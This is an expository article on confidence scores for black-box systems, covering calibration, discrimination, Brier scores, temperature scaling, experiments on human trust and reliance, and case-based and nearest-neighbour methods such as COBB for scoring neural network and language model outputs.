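# Confidence scores and human trust in the conclusions of black-box systems

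## What a confidence score says and what it means to trust one

A black-box system is one whose user sees its output but not how the system produced it. The neural networks that label photographs and the language models that answer questions are black boxes to nearly everyone who uses them. Designers can attach a confidence score to each output. This is a number, usually a percentage, that should give the chance that that particular output is correct. Weather forecasters attached such numbers to their predictions in the early twentieth century, and psychologists later asked ordinary people to do the same with quiz answers. Computer scientists then adopted much of what both groups had learned about checking these numbers.

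Someone who has to act on a single output needs a confidence score for that output. Suppose a doctor asks a neural network whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, and it returns only "no fracture". The doctor knows that the network was right on 70 out of 100 past images. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the network, but it hardly helps with this X-ray because it is the same for every image. Judging by overall accuracy alone, a doctor who would be right 60 times out of 100 without the network should accept every output, which leaves 30 errors in 100 and no way to tell which outputs are wrong. If the doctor would be right 80 times, the same reasoning favours ignoring the network, even on the images where it is almost never wrong. The doctor needs a number that changes from image to image and falls when the risk of error rises. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo,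 Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the same need in medical diagnosis, where a network with low confidence should pass the case to a human doctor.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Research on this subject has to distinguish confidence from trust, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A confidence score is a property of an output. If a network assigns 80% confidence to "no fracture", the score is the same for every reader, and researchers can check its accuracy against a record of past cases.

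*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. This attitude may not match the quality of a system's confidence scores. A doctor may distrust a network with excellent scores because it once missed an obvious fracture, or trust one with worthless scores because its answers are worded confidently. *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems* (Gates, Kisby and Leake, 2019) treats confidence in a system's solutions as one of the factors that affect users' trust.

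Reliance is what the person does with the output. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely, as black boxes usually are. But trust doesn't always determine reliance. A doctor with forty patients waiting may accept the output of a network they distrust, and a doctor who trusts the network may still read every image because the hospital requires it.

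People often rely on automation badly, in two ways that Lee and See call misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where it does not deserve it, and disuse is rejecting automation for things it can do. For a single output, misuse means accepting a wrong answer and disuse means rejecting a correct one. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on outputs and how often those outputs are correct. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), which reports two driving-simulator studies of automated cars, calls this kind of match crucial because drivers use their trust in the car to decide when to let it drive. Designers add confidence scores in the hope that users will accept more of the high-scored outputs and fewer of the low-scored ones, which would improve the match and reduce both misuse and disuse.

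A confidence judgment is standalone when the user gets it without an explanation of the output. "No fracture, 80%" and "probably no fracture" are both standalone. They would not be if the system also showed a heat map of the parts of the image that weighed most in the result. A doctor can use such a map to check the answer, and can reject it immediately if the map highlights the patient's ring and not the bone. Nobody can check a bare 80% that way, so its worth depends entirely on how accurate the system's past scores have been. But it takes only a second to read, and an engineer can test it without examining the system's internals. Guo and colleagues see calibrated scores as a useful extra piece of evidence for users because the decisions of neural networks are so often hard to interpret.

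Confidence in this sense concerns one answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish it from uncertainty, the spread of probability over all the possible answers. If a network assigns a 50% probability to "no fracture", the other 50% might be on one kind of fracture or spread over twenty kinds. The confidence in "no fracture" is the same in both cases, but the uncertainty differs, and a doctor deciding which further test to order would want to know which case applies.

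### Calibration

No single case can show whether a score of 80% was right. If the doctor accepts an output scored 80% and it proves wrong, the score may still have been perfectly good, since one output in five at that level ought to be wrong. The number makes a claim about a group: of all the outputs scored 80%, 80% are correct. A system is calibrated when this holds at every level,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

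As Guo and colleagues point out, no practical system meets this condition perfectly, and no finite record could prove that one did, because a score that can take any value hardly ever takes the same value twice. Researchers therefore sort outputs into bins by score (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs there. A plot of accuracy against score is a reliability diagram, and for a calibrated system the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ outputs in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ has average score $\text{conf}(B_m)$ and accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$,

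$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that scores differ from the observed frequencies by five percentage points on average. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. To find out, researchers also subtract overall accuracy from the average score. A positive result indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. When large errors in one range of scores could be dangerous, researchers may prefer the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

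Estimating calibration takes more data than one might guess. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human confidence, describes a hypothetical assessor who gives a 20% probability to things that happen 35% of the time and an 80% probability to things that happen 70% of the time. In the review's preliminary simulations, such an assessor had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. The choice of cases also matters, because the correction methods that Guo and colleagues tested all assume that future cases come from the same source as the ones used for checking. If a hospital checks a network's scores on adults, it has no guarantee that conclusions scored at 80% will be right 80% of the time for children.

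### Discrimination

A calibrated score can still be useless to the doctor. If the network were right 70% of the time and attached 70% to every output, its scores would match its accuracy exactly, but they wouldn't help the doctor tell which outputs were more likely to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw this problem in training people to be calibrated, since a trainee could give the base rate every time and be extremely well calibrated without providing any information.

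What such a trainee lacks is discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, pick a threshold, accept every output that scores above it, and plot the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted. Then move the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under the resulting curve has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

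$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

This formula uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every percentage with its square, or with a word on a scale from "doubtful" to "certain", would not change AUROC as long as the order and the ties stayed the same. Psychologists who used these curves in experiments on hearing faint signals in noise noticed this early. They first defined confidence ratings as probabilities, then found that categories defined in words were enough to draw the curve. As Lichtenstein and colleagues recount, the field then stopped using the probability scale and lost interest in calibration.

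### The Brier score and honest probabilities

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single score for forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to cheat. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters under existing schemes could end up "playing the system", choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. His remedy was to square the errors. In the form now common, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, each of the $N$ forecasts $p_i$ is a probability, the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and

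$$\text{Brier} = \frac{(p_1 - y_1)^2 + (p_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (p_N - y_N)^2}{N}.$$

Lower is better. For a confidence score, the "event" is that the output is correct. (Brier summed over all the categories, rain and no rain alike, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice this value for a two-way forecast.)

To see why squaring rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but reports $p$. The penalty the forecaster should expect is

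$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the best report is always the honest one. With $q = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Brier predicted that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that "he is fooling nobody but himself". The more obvious rule, which penalises the plain distance between forecast and outcome, does not encourage honest reports. Its expected penalty is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, which for $q = 0.7$ keeps falling as $p$ rises, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%.

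The Brier score also gives credit for discrimination, which means assigning higher probabilities when the event happens than when it doesn't. Brier showed this with ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. If the forecaster had put 30% on rain every time, the score would have been 0.42, even though it did rain 30% of the time. He concluded that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies cannot establish how useful a set of forecasts is, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0% or 100%.

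### Three systems that are right equally often

A worked example separates the measures. Three systems each answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right.

System A gives every answer a confidence score of 70%. System B gives 90% to fifty answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% to the other fifty, 25 of which are right. System C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B, but gives 99% to the better group and 90% to the worse.

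| System | Scores (correct answers) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 50 (45), 50% on 50 (25) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 99% on 50 (45), 90% on 50 (25) | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so ECE does not distinguish them. AUROC compares each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs, and counts a tie as half. In system A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. In system B the correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two scores tie in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850, so its AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. System C ranks the answers in the same order as B, so its AUROC is the same. Its ECE is half of 0.09 (99% against an accuracy of 90%) plus half of 0.40 (90% against 50%), which makes 0.245.

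The Brier score responds to both differences, and a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Lichtenstein and colleagues present, shows how. Group the answers by score. If group $t$ has $n_t$ answers, score $r_t$ and accuracy $c_t$, and overall accuracy is $c$, then

$$\text{Brier} = c(1-c) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(r_t - c_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(c_t - c)^2.$$

The first term depends only on how often the system is right and equals 0.21 for all three systems. The second is a penalty for bad calibration. The third, which Murphy called resolution, is a credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. A has no penalty or credit, so its total is 0.21. B has a credit of 0.04, which brings its total to 0.17. C has the same credit but a penalty of 0.084, so its total is about 0.25, which is worse than that of a system whose scores carry no information.

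Suppose the doctor uses these systems and accepts an answer whenever its score is higher than the doctor's own hit rate, which we assume is the same in both groups of questions. A doctor who would get 60 right alone accepts everything from system A and gets 70. With B, this doctor accepts the answers scored 90% and works out the rest unaided, getting 45 + 30 = 75. A doctor who would get 80 right alone gains nothing from A and gets 85 with B. With C, both doctors see no score below 90%, so they accept everything and get 70. The better doctor therefore makes ten more errors with C than with no system.

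So calibration and discrimination are different properties, and a user who takes scores at face value needs both. Calibration is easier to add afterwards. Anyone with a record of C's past answers can work out that those scored 99% are right 90% of the time and those scored 90% are right 50% of the time, then relabel the scores to get system B. Relabelling can't turn A into B, because A's scores don't separate the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be. For an engineer, C is therefore arguably the better starting point, even though A has the better Brier score. But a doctor who has only the number on the screen is better off with A.

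### From rain forecasts to neural networks

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction include a number showing how certain the forecaster was. Historians long took this as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasting, although Murphy (1998) reports in *The early history of probability forecasts* that parts of the reasoning are older. When Cooke checked 1,951 predictions, those he had marked "almost certain" had come true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. His weights were not percentages, so we cannot tell whether they were calibrated, but they clearly discriminated between more and less reliable predictions.

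Later forecasters used percentages. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave rain too high a probability over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural tendency to hedge, because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than a failure to predict it. Practice seems to have made forecasts more accurate. When the Weather Bureau collected precipitation forecasts from across the United States in 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities for the nearest forecast period were off by an average of only three percentage points. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities.

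People without that practice did much worse. In the standard laboratory task, a participant picks one of two answers to a general-knowledge question and then gives a probability between 50% and 100% that the pick is right. Many groups were overconfident on this task, but the pattern depends on difficulty. In 1962 the psychologist Oskamp asked students, trainees and clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. The students were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, all three groups were underconfident, with 87% correct and 83% confidence. Psychologists call this shift from overconfidence on hard questions to underconfidence on easy ones the hard–easy effect.

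Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested people on extremely hard questions, such as whether a child in Europe or in Asia had drawn a sketch, and whether a stock would rise or fall over three weeks. Participants were right 53% and 47% of the time, which is about chance, and their confidence had no visible relation to whether they were right. Across sixteen experiments they ran, average confidence rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, but it varied too little. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on equally difficult general ones, so expertise as such did not help.

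Researchers disagree about how much of the hard–easy effect is psychological. On a scale that starts at 50%, nobody can be underconfident about a set of questions that people mostly get wrong, so the task itself produces some overconfidence on hard questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that good calibration is impossible on deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia. Some later critics found that people were well calibrated when questions were sampled randomly from a natural domain instead of chosen by an experimenter. Others found that the effect nearly vanished once they corrected for the ends of the scale and for statistical dependence between the measures. These criticisms weaken the claim that humans are overconfident by nature, but not the finding that confidence can differ from accuracy.

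A neural network that sorts images into classes computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability is the obvious confidence score. Work from 2005 had found such scores well calibrated on tasks with two classes, but Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but it was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

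"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that miscalibration grew with the depth and width of networks and with some newer training methods, though it did not claim to prove a cause. It suggested that the problem comes from the way networks are trained. Training minimises negative log likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by moving those probabilities closer to 100%. The network then assigns inflated probabilities to new images too, and is wrong more often than they imply. In one training run, the error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty rose, because the network's probability estimates got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

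The remedy that worked best was also nearly the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\text{score} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose $T$ to minimise the negative log likelihood on a set of examples kept out of training. For three classes with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets 84% with $T = 1$ and 63% with $T = 2$. The top class doesn't change, so the network's answer and accuracy stay the same. On the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A much more flexible correction, with a full matrix of weights, raised ECE to 25.49%, because its many parameters overfitted the small set of examples. Guo and colleagues inferred that the miscalibration of these networks is close to a single stretch of the whole scale.

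Not every distortion is that simple, and system C is a case in point. If its questions have two possible answers each, the best single temperature is about 3.1. That turns its 99% and 90% into roughly 82% and 67%, and halves ECE without removing it. A correction with two parameters, which multiplies the log-odds of each score by 0.92 and then subtracts 2.01, recovers system B exactly. Discrimination survives either treatment, and neither improves it. (With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of scores between different inputs, but it has no information about which answers are wrong beyond what the logits already contain.)

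*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes the method as the simplest and most effective correction after training. But the models that need calibrating have changed. Hu and colleagues argue that classification measures such as ECE are no longer sufficient for language models, which remain overconfident and whose free text has no single class probability, since many different strings can express the same answer.

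### How experiments measure trust and reliance

All the measures so far can be computed without involving users. Finding out how a score affects people takes an experiment, with separate measures for trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour.

Experimenters mostly measure trust by asking participants how much they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system", usually on a five- or seven-point scale, after each case or at the end of the session. These ratings are easy to collect and address the attitude directly, but they depend on how a participant reads the words. A single rating at the end also cannot show whether the participant trusted the right outputs.

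A common way to measure reliance is to have participants answer a question alone, see the system's answer, with or without a confidence score, and then give a final answer. Experimenters often pay for correct final answers, so that participants earn less when they decide badly. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the system's. But this includes cases where the participant already agreed with the system. If a participant's first answers match the system's on 60 questions out of 100, the agreement rate is 60% even if the participant ignores the system. The switch rate avoids this by counting only the questions where the first answer differed from the system's, 40 in this example, and measuring the share on which the participant adopted the system's answer.

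Even the switch rate measures only how much a participant relies on the system. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, and in those 40 disagreements the system is right 25 times and the participant 15 times. Two participants each switch 24 times, a rate of 60%. The first switches in 21 of the 25 cases where the system is right and in 3 of the 15 where it is wrong. The second switches in 15 of the 25 and 9 of the 15, which is 60% of each group. The first ends up with 33 correct answers out of 40 and the second with 21, fewer than the 25 they would have got by always switching. The wrong switches (3 against 9) are misuse and the missed ones (4 against 10) are disuse. An experimenter has to count them separately to see that the first participant's reliance is well calibrated and the second's is not.

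When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, reliance comes in degrees, which fits Lee and See's remark that it is often a graded process. The measure here is the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{system's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

A participant who first estimates 200, sees the system's 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of one half.

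Experimenters isolate the effect of a confidence score by comparing a group that sees the scores with a group that sees only the answers, then comparing reliance at high and low scores within the first group. A participant who switches to the system's answer as often at 50% as at 90% has not used the score, even if they say they trust it. Switching more often at 90% shows that they have used it, but whether this improves their final answers depends on the scores' calibration and discrimination and on what the participant already knew.

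## A case-based second opinion on a neural network

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence score that the network has already computed, but some black boxes don't output one. A network that predicts house prices usually returns just a price, and a company that sells access to a language model may not release the model's probabilities. In these cases, one option is to run a second system on the same problem, preferably one whose workings people can follow, and to base the confidence score on how closely the two systems' answers agree.

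Case-based reasoning suits this role. A case-based system keeps a library of solved problems. For each new problem, it retrieves the most similar old ones, reuses their solution and adjusts it if circumstances differ. Once someone has confirmed the result, the system adds the new case to the library. An estate agent does much the same when pricing a house from recent sales of similar houses nearby. *Case-Based Reasoning at General Electric*, by Cheetham, Varma and Goebel, describes how the company used such systems to diagnose faults in X-ray machines, locomotives and aircraft engines, to appraise homes for its mortgage business, and to find the right pigments for custom-coloured plastics.

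### Scoring confidence in a case-based solution

An appraisal based on five nearly identical houses in one street deserves more confidence than one based on a single house across town. Cheetham (2000), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence*, proposed a statistical method for calculating this confidence, so that users would know when to use a system's results. The calculation takes little computing because it uses by-products of finding the solution (Cheetham and Bonissone, 2005, *Fuzzy case-based reasoning for decision making*).

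Gates and colleagues, who adopted the method for their own system, describe its steps. The designer first sets a scale that converts error into confidence. On their scale, an error below 5% is "good" and gets a confidence between 0.75 and 1. An error between 5% and 10% is "questionable" and gets 0.5 to 0.75, and anything worse is "poor" and gets less than 0.5.

Next come the indicators, which are quantities that might reveal whether a solution is reliable. Suppose the system retrieves the $k$ cases closest to the new problem and picks the solution they best support. Gates and colleagues considered five indicators:

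- the similarity between the problem and the closest case with that solution
- the sum of the similarities of all the retrieved cases with that solution
- the average of those similarities
- the number of retrieved cases with that solution
- the percentage of retrieved cases with that solution

(With $k$ fixed, the number and the percentage carry the same information.) To choose among the indicators, the designer runs C4.5, an algorithm that builds a decision tree. The tree separates correctly solved past cases from incorrectly solved ones by testing one indicator at a time, with the most informative tests at the top. The designer keeps the indicators that appear highest in the tree.

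Each indicator then needs a fuzzy preference function, which converts its value into a confidence. To build one, the designer takes each case out of the library in turn, has the system solve it from the remaining cases, and records the indicator's value and the error. A cubic curve through these points gives the expected error for each value of the indicator. The designer simplifies the curve into straight segments and uses the scale to translate error into confidence. For a new problem, the system looks up the confidence for each indicator and averages them. Suppose one indicator points to an error of 4% and another to 8%. If confidence falls evenly within each band of the scale, these errors give confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, and the solution gets 0.70.

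The 0.70 depends on bands that the designer chose and is not a 70% chance of being correct. A designer who counted errors of up to 10% as "good" would get a higher number for the same solution. Gates and colleagues call the value a "degree of belief" that the solution is correct, but the procedure does not check how often solutions with a value of 0.70 turn out to be right.

### Three formulas for the network's confidence

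COBB, short for Case-based cOnfidence for Black Box, uses these techniques to score another system's answers. Gates and colleagues train a neural network and a case-based system on the same data and give both every new problem. The user gets the network's answer, and the case-based system is used only for the score. The method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, so an answer that departs from what similar past cases suggest should get a lower score. Gates and colleagues write that users can treat the scores as "standalone confidence judgments", as in earlier work on confidence, although COBB could also show them the retrieved case.

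The score can draw on four quantities, each between 0 and 1. The distance $d$ measures how far apart the two systems' answers are, and $c$ is the case-based system's confidence in its answer. The other two quantities each describe a system as a whole. The competence $m$ reflects the range of problems the case library can solve, and $a$ is the network's overall accuracy.

The naive method uses only the first two:

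$$s_{\text{naive}} = |c - d|.$$

When the case-based system is confident, the score is high if the answers are close and low if they are far apart.

The fuzzy-preference method treats $c$ and $d$ as indicators of the network's error. It fits a preference function to each of them on the training data, $g_c$ and $g_d$, and averages the results:

$$s_{\text{fuzzy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(g_c(c) + g_d(d)\bigr).$$

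The weighted-average method uses all four quantities. With the weights that Gates and colleagues settled on,

$$s_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{3(1-d) + 0.25\,c + 1.5\,m + 3a}{7.75}.$$

Take a competence of 0.7 and a network accuracy of 0.9. The naive and weighted methods then give these scores (the fuzzy-preference score depends on the fitted curves):

| Case-based confidence $c$ | Distance $d$ | Naive score | Weighted score |
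|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The last row shows the flaw in the naive method. The case-based system has almost no confidence in its own answer, and the network gives a very different one. Neither fact supports the network's answer, yet it gets the highest naive score in the table. Gates and colleagues foresaw this problem and kept the formula as a simple baseline.

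The weighted method avoids that result, but when the two answers are far apart, it gives the network 0.55 if the case-based system is confident and 0.53 if it isn't. One would expect the opposite, since a confident contradiction is a better reason for doubt than an unconfident one. This happens because the formula adds the case-based system's confidence, $c$, to the score whether or not the systems agree. The weight on $c$ is so small that the mistake has little effect, but the case-based confidence therefore also contributes little even where it should.

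### How well the scores ranked the network's errors

Gates and colleagues tested COBB on four public datasets in which the answer is a number. The network was a standard multi-layer perceptron. The case-based system returned the answer of the closest past case, using feature weights that the researchers set by hand and did not tune. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell within a fixed distance of the true value.

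| Dataset | Cases | Network accuracy | Ranking by weighted score | Ranking by case-based confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Hardware | 209 | 23.7% | weak to moderate | almost none |
| Student performance in Portuguese | 649 | 97.6% | weak to moderate | almost none |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 9.4% | very strong | almost none |
| SML | 4,137 | 70.2% | very strong | very strong |

The ranking columns describe Spearman's rank correlation. For each set of $n$ test cases, the researchers ranked the outputs from lowest to highest score, and again from highest to lowest error. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$, and there are no ties,

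$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means that a higher score always goes with a smaller error. Suppose four outputs have errors of 1%, 2%, 5% and 9%, and scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Only the middle two scores are in the wrong order, so $\rho$ is 0.8.

The weighted average was the most consistent of the three methods. It beat the other two on Computer Hardware and student performance, and roughly tied with the fuzzy-preference method on Airfoil, where the naive scores correlated weakly in the wrong direction. On SML all three did equally well, but no better than the case-based system's confidence in its own answer. On the other three datasets, that confidence had almost no relation to the network's error. This surprised Gates and colleagues, who had hypothesized that it would be a good predictor. They concluded that the indicators predict well when combined.

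Competence and accuracy are the same for every output in a test set, so they add the same amount to every score and don't affect the ranking. Without them, the weighted method ranks outputs by $12(1-d) + c$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, it can't reverse the order of two outputs whose distances differ by more than a twelfth. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the distance between the two answers. Gates and colleagues report that keeping the small weight on $c$ improved performance, but they compared the method only with case-based confidence alone and random scores. They did not test distance alone, so we can't tell how much the rest of the formula adds.

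It is also unclear how far to trust the weights. They came from hill climbing, a search that makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the result. Gates and colleagues refer readers to their evaluation section for details, but they mention neither the weights nor the data behind them there. If the search used the test cases, the results make the method look better than it is. The effect would probably be small, because only the ratio of 12 to 1 in the formula affects the ranking. If the search tried to improve the rank correlation, the weights on competence and accuracy are arbitrary, because other values would have produced the same correlation.

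These weights matter a great deal to someone who reads the score as a percentage. Like AUROC, rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Gates and colleagues chose it because they wanted to find the outputs that deserve more scrutiny and thought that a user could rescale the numbers later. But the airfoil network was accurate 9.4% of the time, and if its competence is assumed to be 0.7, the weighted score must fall between 0.17 and 0.59. Even the lowest possible score is higher than the network's accuracy, so the scores must be overconfident on average, even though they ranked the errors on this dataset very well.

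The airfoil result may also be weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. If the case-based system's answers were mostly close to the truth, the distance between the two systems' answers would nearly equal the network's error, so the two would automatically correlate strongly. But then the user should take the case-based answer and ignore the network, as Gates and colleagues acknowledge. They designed COBB for networks that outperform the case-based system, and none of their four datasets paired an accurate network with an inaccurate case-based system. They also did not show the scores to any users, so the experiment does not show whether people would rely on the network more wisely with COBB.

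### Scores from nearest neighbours

A research group in the Netherlands worked on a similar idea and did talk to users. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, argue that a confidence score should be accurate, and that people should also be able to understand how the system computes it and anticipate how it will change. Their measure applies to systems that choose a label, such as a diagnosis. It keeps a memory of past cases with their true labels and finds the $k$ most similar to the new one. It then splits them into the set $S^+$, whose true label matches the system's current advice, and the set $S^-$, whose true label differs. With a weight $w_i$ for each case, usually larger for more similar cases, the confidence is

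$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i - \sum_{j \in S^-} w_j}{\sum_{i \in S^+} w_i + \sum_{j \in S^-} w_j}.$$

The result runs from −1, when every neighbour contradicts the advice, to +1, when every neighbour supports it. If eight out of ten equally weighted neighbours support a diagnosis, $C$ is 0.6. A doctor who saw "0.6" would probably read it as 60%, although 80% of the similar cases had that diagnosis. One sentence that van der Waa and colleagues suggest for explaining the score puts $C$ directly before the word "confident", which makes that mistake easier.

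They compared the measure with the scores that three types of classifier produce for themselves, on handwritten digits and on diagnoses of heart disease, and found it equally accurate. The test was lenient, because it counted a confidence value as accurate if it was zero or above for a correct output and below zero for a wrong one, whatever its size. The classifiers were right on 97% to 99% of the digits, so a measure that always returned +1 would have scored 97% to 99%. The same objection applies to the 87% accuracy they report for a network on ships. A more useful result came from a simulation in which they abruptly shifted the data. The measure, whose memory replaces its oldest cases with new ones, adapted almost as well as a classifier that they retrained after every case.

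The first group of users operated ships that an autopilot holds in position, for example while an oil tanker is connected to a rig. A neural network warns them when the ship is likely to drift. Van der Waa and colleagues described three ways of computing confidence to several of these operators: their own case-based measure, softmax probabilities, and Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to a classifier's scores. The operators understood the case-based measure best and could reproduce its reasoning for new situations, but they preferred softmax. They explained that estimating confidence was hard in their own work, so they expected a good method to be complicated. Some later proposed combining the two because the case-based measure seemed too simple to be accurate. When people have no record of a standalone score's accuracy, they may judge it by how sophisticated its source sounds.

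The second group of 40 people answered an online survey about an imaginary self-driving car. They rated past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding how the car computed its confidence, and they ranked advice without further information last. Neither study measured whether people followed good advice more often than bad. Van der Waa and colleagues left the effects on use and task performance to future work.

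How such scores compare with a classifier's own confidence is clearer from a study at Google. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a "trust score", which despite its name is a confidence score and not a measure of anyone's attitude. For each class, the method first discards a fraction of the training examples that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. If $H_y$ is what remains of class $y$, and the classifier assigns input $x$ to class $h$, the score is

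$$\xi = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest } H_y \text{ with } y \neq h}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } H_h}.$$

An input that lies 2 units from its predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class has a score of 6/2, or 3. If the classifier had predicted the other class, the score would be 2/6, or about 0.33, which is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. The score has no upper limit, so it is not a percentage. Jiang and colleagues tested only how well it ranked correct outputs above incorrect ones.

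On five small datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions more reliably than the classifiers' own confidence. But the advantage shrank as the researchers trained a network to higher accuracy. It mostly disappeared on larger image datasets, and the result was essentially negative on CIFAR-100, the set of photographs in 100 categories on which Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. A plausible reason is that distances between images, even when computed from a network's internal layers, are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The output may still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier is often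 wrong in some regions of the data.

One method, from *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines the classifier's own confidence with evidence from similar past cases. It starts from the classifier's confidence and generally raises it when the output is correct and similar cases lie close by.

### Separate correctness predictors for language models

Distance is even harder to measure with language models, because two paragraphs can share most of their words but differ in the one that matters. Researchers have therefore replaced the library of cases with a second language model. They collect many questions and answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the second model to predict the mark. Like COBB, this method requires no access to the black box's internals.

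An outside system may be at a disadvantage here, because a language model might have information about its own answers that no other system can get, such as whether it retrieved a fact or made one up. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When the models could also read the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, apparently because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

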